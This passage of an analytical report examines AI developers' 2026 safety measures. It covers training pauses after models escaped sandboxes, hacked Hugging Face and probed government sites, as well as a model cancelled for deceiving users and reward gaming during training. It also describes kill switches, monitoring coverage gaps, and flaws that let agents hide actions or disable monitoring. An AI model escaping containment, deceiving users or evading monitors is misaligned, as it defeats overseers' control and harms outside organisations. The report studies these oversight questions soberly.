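Lawsuits and investigations accompanied these steps. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued, and Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police to alarming conversations. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) lists several of these cases. In October, eight state attorneys general sued, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports. They alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT's agreeable manner reinforced delusions. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update 18 months earlier because it was too agreeable, although some of the conversations behind the lawsuits may predate the withdrawal.

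On 30 October OpenAI announced more measures. ChatGPT would no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even when a question looked harmless. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, it would also give everyone, including adults, less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information was available elsewhere. The chatbot would be able to end conversations in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI could pause the account of anyone who had several such conversations. In November OpenAI added warning screens and 24-hour suspensions for people who ask for sexual material involving children.

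Restrictions on teenagers probably reduce ChatGPT usage only slightly, since teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to OpenAI figures cited in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The limits for all users may reduce usage more, since historians, novelists and journalists also ask about past attacks.

OpenAI kept adding to these protections for 14 months and did not announce the removal of any major one, so they appear to tighten without loosening. But a new lawsuit or critical report came every few months, which could have hidden any tendency for the protections to weaken. Lawsuits also last for years, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep monitoring the risk after news coverage ends.

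Counting protections also overstates how well they work. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that in early October Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, gave the product that rating after extensive testing. The group found that the system often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The distress notifications, which OpenAI had introduced a year earlier, were still in place but gave families much less protection than their presence in the settings suggested.

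OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The company made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. If it regularly publishes the number of referrals and the number of conversations its reviewers examined, outsiders could see whether it keeps looking for threats as carefully after the lawsuits end.

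## The training pauses of 2026

Stopping training costs an AI developer much more than capping a chatbot's conversations. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. By October, OpenAI had stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic had paused some of its own for several weeks. Each pause came within weeks of an incident, as the feedback model predicts. But a worrying capability test, an open letter, pressure from attorneys general and preparations for two share sales all fell in the same period. Anthropic had also begun one of its largest safety efforts in April, three months before anyone disclosed an incident.

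Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Developers often let the model run code or use other tools at this stage, so a model that oversteps its limits can do damage long before its release.

### Anthropic's precautions in the spring

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several steps the company took before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main RL environments, the simulated settings where a model practises, for about a month. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them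 back only after fixing them.

Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

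Anthropic says it acted because Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers and because its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. On that account, the trigger was growing capability. Anthropic described escapes by Mythos that same April, so it probably knew of near misses when it reassigned the engineers, though it does not give them as a reason. Anthropic published this account on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along. The effort overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models, and the incidents the company disclosed in July happened in such tests.

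### July: the break-in and the letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and said it was imposing strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). It later said it had immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The response still began late, because Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

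On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Meta also disclosed autonomous hacking, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

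On 28 July, between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison later put the total at 1,324, so about six in seven signed on the first day.

Many of the signatories were senior staff. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI when its superalignment team collapsed, also signed.

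The statement's signatories argue that the world may need more time to deal with new risks, but that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems designing and training their own successors. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

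In June, Altman and Pachocki had already called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

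The letter describes the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which neither firm will slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then each slowed some of their work without any agreement, which does not quite fit that case. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A short pause in part of the work may not set a company back enough to put it out of the race, whereas the letter was about slowing the whole frontier.

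### August: Astra and two announcements

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

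By contrast, Anthropic published a 186-page report a week later, on 14 August, and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. It also introduced automated monitoring of models that use tools during RL and testing. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

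Anthropic announced on 31 August that, after its incidents, it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". It had also paused outside organisations' hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the RL had resumed by then.

This fits poorly with Anthropic's statement on 14 August that no pause would be necessary. If the pause began soon after the July disclosures, some training had probably already stopped by that day. Both accounts could be true, because the August report was about whether Anthropic could keep developing its most capable models with the right safeguards in place, and the company told Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that the pauses gave it time to install such safeguards. But a reader of the August report would probably not have guessed that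 any training had stopped.

On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

### The second pause at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. It resumed on 1 October, with its models cut off from the live internet. Some copies of a news-agency report misprint the start date as 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days.

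OpenAI had already paused training for five days when it announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites that summer. The public reaction to that disclosure therefore cannot have caused the pause, although Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presents the decision as following the disclosure. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and by 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

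| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its main RL environments for a month; most new product features | Growing capability and overstretched checks |
| July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | The capability finding |
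| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Both, by its own account |
| Several weeks, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Its own incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unintended internet access by a research model |

### What the pauses cost

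OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published few figures. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but it excludes the engineers' time and the delay.

The two dated pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year. This total partly overstates the loss, because the August pause covered only some RL while other research and product work continued. It also leaves out the time the largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

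Monitoring continues to use computing after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting it. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work made up a quarter of OpenAI's total computing, for instance, monitoring would add 5% to the total. OpenAI has not published what proportion of its computing it monitors, and it says the overhead varies a great deal from one job to another.

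Anthropic did not estimate how much money or computing its spring effort or summer pause used. The spring effort seems to have taken more staff time, since it occupied about 150 engineers and held up most new features. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, says that the company's RL pause seems smaller than OpenAI's and that Anthropic said little about it.

### Which causes fit the dates

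The incidents are the explanation that best fits the pauses. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in, more than two weeks before the Astra finding. Its two-week pause probably also came before that finding. The Associated Press placed the pause in July. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August, so it began by 4 August if the two weeks were over by then. Anthropic also paused after finding the three cases in its own records.

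OpenAI put less weight on the break-in. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Companies have a reason to prefer this account, because it makes them look as if they planned ahead rather than reacted in alarm.

The September pause is harder to explain by the size of the incident alone. OpenAI said it had contained the event, and Altman still called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe the company had seen. Yet the September pause seems to have been at least as broad as the one in August, which is the opposite of habituation. If perceived risk halves every six months, as in the illustrative model, about four fifths of July's level remained on 20 September, so a lesser event could have triggered a pause. A company that has paused once may also find it easier to pause again,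 because it knows which jobs to stop and how to restart them.

The capability finding was a separate trigger, at least for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development "as required" by its framework. The company had published the relevant rule more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and the rule would have applied without it. But invoking the rule took judgment, since the tests had shown only that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and a company in a security crisis may reach that conclusion sooner. Further tests confirmed that conclusion on 1 September, which suggests that the first judgment was not just a reaction to the crisis.

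Staff pressure cannot explain the first stoppage, which came a week before the letter, but it may have affected what followed. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roon, a writer on X widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the August pauses a possible success for Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI borrowed the letter's vocabulary in the title of its announcement, "Pacing model development". It also had reason to worry about losing people, since its heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, along with two other senior staff who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

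"Staff pressure" is a slightly misleading name because some of the people applying the pressure ran the companies. Amodei signed the letter, and so did the chief scientist who briefed reporters on OpenAI's pause.

Politicians pushed in both directions. The attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve its records also warned it not to punish whistleblowers. Announcing the letter, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accused the company of downplaying the breach and said it may have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws. The attorneys general did not demand a stop to training, but their actions made the likely consequences of another incident more serious. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the incidents "a warning shot to us all", but it came on 3 September, after both companies had announced their August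 pauses. After the September pause, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

His administration had nevertheless held up several models that summer. It had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Both companies therefore knew that officials could impose a delay and may have preferred to choose their own, though neither has said so in any document.

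The planned share offerings are the weakest explanation for the timing. Both companies were reportedly already preparing to go public, at valuations of around a trillion dollars, before the break-in. A listing also gives a company reasons both for and against pausing, since investors dislike product delays but also dislike lawsuits, and a second break-in during a share sale could be ruinous. The offerings may better explain why the companies publicised their pauses. Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a rival. If that is right, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic's, even though Anthropic had already stopped the work for its own reasons.

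### Pauses that nobody could plan for or check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August measures a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Roon made a similar complaint and hoped that next time the companies would slow down before a loss of control.

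The three publicised pauses were hard to predict. They lasted two weeks, "several weeks" and 11 days, and no company had said beforehand what would end one. In September OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delay for a fixed period. On this view an open-ended pause is not a flaw, provided that the standard is public and someone other than the developer can tell when a model meets it. OpenAI's Critical rule came closest to meeting these conditions because outsiders could read it before it applied, but OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached that level and whether the safeguards were good enough.

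Verification was even weaker. The public learned of OpenAI's August pause when it was apparently over, of Anthropic's when most of the work had resumed, and of the September one on its fifth day. Rivals have no reason to hold back in response to a pause they cannot see, and if they hear about it afterwards, they may only learn that they have gained ground. The detection delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model has a counterpart here, since a firm that cannot show its restraint gets none in return. Both companies brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents, but neither company's August announcement mentions anyone outside the company confirming that training had stopped.

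Anthropic concedes much of this. In its August post, it distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. Within a company, safety takes priority over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field, Anthropic says, must be "legible and verifiable" and needs governments to take part. It claims to have done only the first kind. Freedman doubts that even pacing within a company is secure, and told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company. OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

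## What remained after training resumed

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026, ending its pause. The safeguards that remained were mostly equipment and rules: isolated training systems, a central way to stop research jobs, automated monitors and compulsory reviews. OpenAI added to these over the next two months, and neither it nor Anthropic is known to have withdrawn a major safeguard in that time. However, OpenAI narrowed a promise about how much outsiders would see.

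### What OpenAI built

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier models now train without live internet access. Each model works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software inside it can reach. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out of these environments.

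During the September pause, some attempts to escape sandboxes and reach the internet succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and a stronger model might find ones that the testers missed.

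The internet ban applies only during training. Once employees start using a model for their own work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. Once someone cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The check happens where the model runs, so a badly written job cannot skip it. If Control Room fails, all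 requests are blocked. At the time of the announcement this rule covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI wants to cut the 35-second delay to zero. The delay matters less than the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, because the 35 seconds start only after that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

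OpenAI's monitors now cover all frontier reinforcement learning, all evaluations and employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July Hugging Face break-in through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI had already studied the July break-in when it expanded the monitors.

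In late September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Its draft guidelines included written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A case for a single job is presumably much shorter than the comprehensive argument OpenAI described in September, so "safety case" may now mean a less demanding document.

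A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. An internal advisory group and a board committee may examine the decision, but OpenAI's published wording does not require them to.

| Measure | Status by late November | Who had tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet | In force since 1 October | OpenAI's own models, continuously |
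| Control Room | In use across research; instant stopping still an aim | OpenAI |
| Safety cases | Required for research jobs that use agents; OpenAI was still writing a fuller framework in late September | OpenAI's own approvers |
| Reviews before staff use and release | Required | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of agents | All frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and staff use of Codex | METR and Redwood Research, but only the version in place by 21 July |
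| Telling organisations about unauthorised activity | More than 100 told by 23 October | Each organisation can check only its own case |

Several of these measures were unfinished in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that at that point only some work on Astra met the new security standards, and many jobs were waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments. The company therefore kept tightening its systems for at least three months after the break-in.

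A pause costs a developer more with every week it lasts, but most of the cost of Control Room or an isolated cluster comes at the start. Once either is built, removing it saves little. In the illustrative model, its relative cost has fallen, so it should survive a much larger drop in perceived risk.

Monitoring and reviews are more vulnerable because they keep taking money or time. OpenAI has to keep paying for the extra computing that monitoring uses, and a spokesperson said it would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Reviews delay releases. Both could weaken without being abolished if approvers accepted safety cases with less evidence or staff raised the level of suspicion needed to trigger an alert, and outsiders would still see the same list of measures.

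### What METR and Redwood found

The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They set out to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to assess whether an agent could, in principle, avoid the monitoring.

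CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that OpenAI's monitors could examine only 75 to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. An agent could also have used one flaw to hide hundreds of its recent actions, and two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. Another weakness might have let Codex agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the employee running them could do.

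OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed, though they expected more openness in future.

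The review covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so it cannot show how well the expanded version works. But its coverage figure provides a baseline, and a 2027 review that measured coverage in the same way would show whether the share of monitored traffic had risen and stayed up. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader review of the monitors, though they had not settled its scope by mid-November.

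### A promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" inside OpenAI. On 16 November the company named four organisations and described what each would do. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
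- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

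In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

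None of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which requires outside assessment but not employee-like access.

OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise within about nine weeks. But the programme still gives outsiders more access than the summer review, in which two researchers spent three weeks at OpenAI.

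Around the time training resumed, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on outside review, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, cites a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described, but gives no details.

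Outsiders cannot settle that dispute. Whoever is right, employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to share less, and the evaluators depend partly on what employees tell them.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic gave outsiders broader access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

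METR is the only evaluator with this access. Others receive less information, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, Anthropic had made the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

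Even METR's terms were in doubt shortly before the announcement. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

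METR had already used its access to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It began this work before the embedded programme and published the results on 5 November. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of it was commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

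Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for AI research at the ability to compress two years of past progress into one. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Benchmark progress is an imperfect measure of the threshold, which concerns what AI can do, because more computing power and staff also speed up progress.

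Crossing the threshold would not automatically make Anthropic stop, because its policy promises a delay only in two cases. Anthropic probably cannot claim to have no near competitor, since Google and OpenAI are close behind, and it is unlikely to have enough evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic did delay training its next model in November.

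Anthropic's Risk Reports have received more outside scrutiny than its policy requires. Version 3.0 of the policy says only that the company will "work towards" comprehensive outside review, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but METR had reviewed several of the reports by October. In a later review, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

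The same post quotes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies. Amodei listed precautions that had cost Anthropic money, including biological safeguards strict enough to block legitimate scientists. Competitors use this to win customers, but Anthropic intends to keep the safeguards. Calvin pointed to huge purchases of computing power, the weaker scaling policy and a letter to Congress that attributed the summer's break-outs to misconfiguration rather than the model's goals. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He said the policy changes were necessary for flexibility and the purchases were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down.

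### New models and rivals that did not pause

Companies kept releasing models rapidly despite the safeguards. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 28 October, while only selected users had access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

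OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it deceived users about what it had done and went beyond its instructions more often than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore arrived between two and seven weeks after the cancelled model would have. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases, and this cancellation is the clearest example. But release dates are generally a poor measure of precaution, because a quick release may follow either a lenient review or a strict one that the model passed.

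When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before OpenAI's upgrade, but Gemini 4 Carbon had already overtaken the other models, so the second exception arguably applied. Two companies trying to reward each other's restraint would face the same difficulty whenever a third did not hold back.

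There is much less evidence of change at the companies that did not pause. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models in February and March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outside review at all four companies therefore began before the summer's incidents, and the two that had paused training then announced the main extensions of it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord. As of late September, Google was still only planning a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, to be set up by early 2027.

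Meta had disclosed autonomous hacking by its models in the summer but did not publicise a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August. xAI's Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that companies unsure of a product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Neither statement commits a company to a particular safeguard.

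No Chinese developer took part in METR's review, signed the accord or belongs to the planned standards body. Leading Chinese companies may have tightened their internal controls, but these arrangements give outsiders no way to find out.

### Why two months cannot show decay

Only 65 days passed between 1 October and 5 December, which is long enough to detect very rapid relaxation. Within 65 days of limiting Bing conversations, Microsoft had already relaxed the limit by three quarters. No similar relaxation is visible in OpenAI's training controls.

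If the increase in OpenAI's precautions faded more slowly, with a half-life of six months, 78% of it would remain after 65 days. If it faded as slowly as the increase in flood insurance take-up, which took more than five years to fall by half, over 97% would remain. Nobody outside the company can measure the strictness of a safety review accurately enough to detect either decline.

The illustrative model gives a similar result. Suppose the July break-in and the September breach each added 1 to OpenAI's perceived risk. That risk would have been about 1.8 on 20 September and 1.3 on 5 December. A precaution with a relative cost of 0.5 would last until August 2027 if no new incident extended it. By early December, only measures that were barely worth taking when perceived risk was highest would have lapsed, possibly including a training pause.

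Outside pressure has also not let up long enough to show whether precautions would fade without it. California sued OpenAI the same week the company named its assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and Florida had asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its safeguards. These pressures could keep precautions in place even if executives were no longer alarmed.

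The first useful checks should come in 2027. Apollo's four-month period ends around March, Transluce plans to return early in the year, and late March will be six months after the September breach. If OpenAI allows the second review of its monitors, METR could compare the result with its estimate of 75 to 94% for July.

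## What kept practices steady across the cases

Some precautions outlived the alarm that prompted them by decades, and others faded within weeks. Side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | Trigger | Measure | Who bore the cost | What happened afterwards | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination in England and Wales | Vaccine scares, 1974 and 1998 | Childhood vaccination | Parents, who feared side effects | Coverage fell for four or five years, then slowly recovered | None exactly: fear of the precaution reduced it |
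| Flood insurance | A large local flood | Insurance policies | Homeowners | Take-up rose 9%; the rise was gone after nine years | Spike and decay |
| Drug makers | A serious drug error | Testing and trials | The company | Other priorities returned | Spike and decay |
| Coal mines | A death at the mine | Safer working, visible only in later accident rates | The mine | Risk fell 85%, then returned within about five years | Spike and decay |
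| Nuclear peer review | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO's inspections | Utilities | Still running, with lighter visits for the best plants since 2021 | Ratchet |
| Reactor corrosion checks | The Davis-Besse near miss, 2002 | Specialist visits | Utilities | INPO widened them in 2016 | Ratchet |
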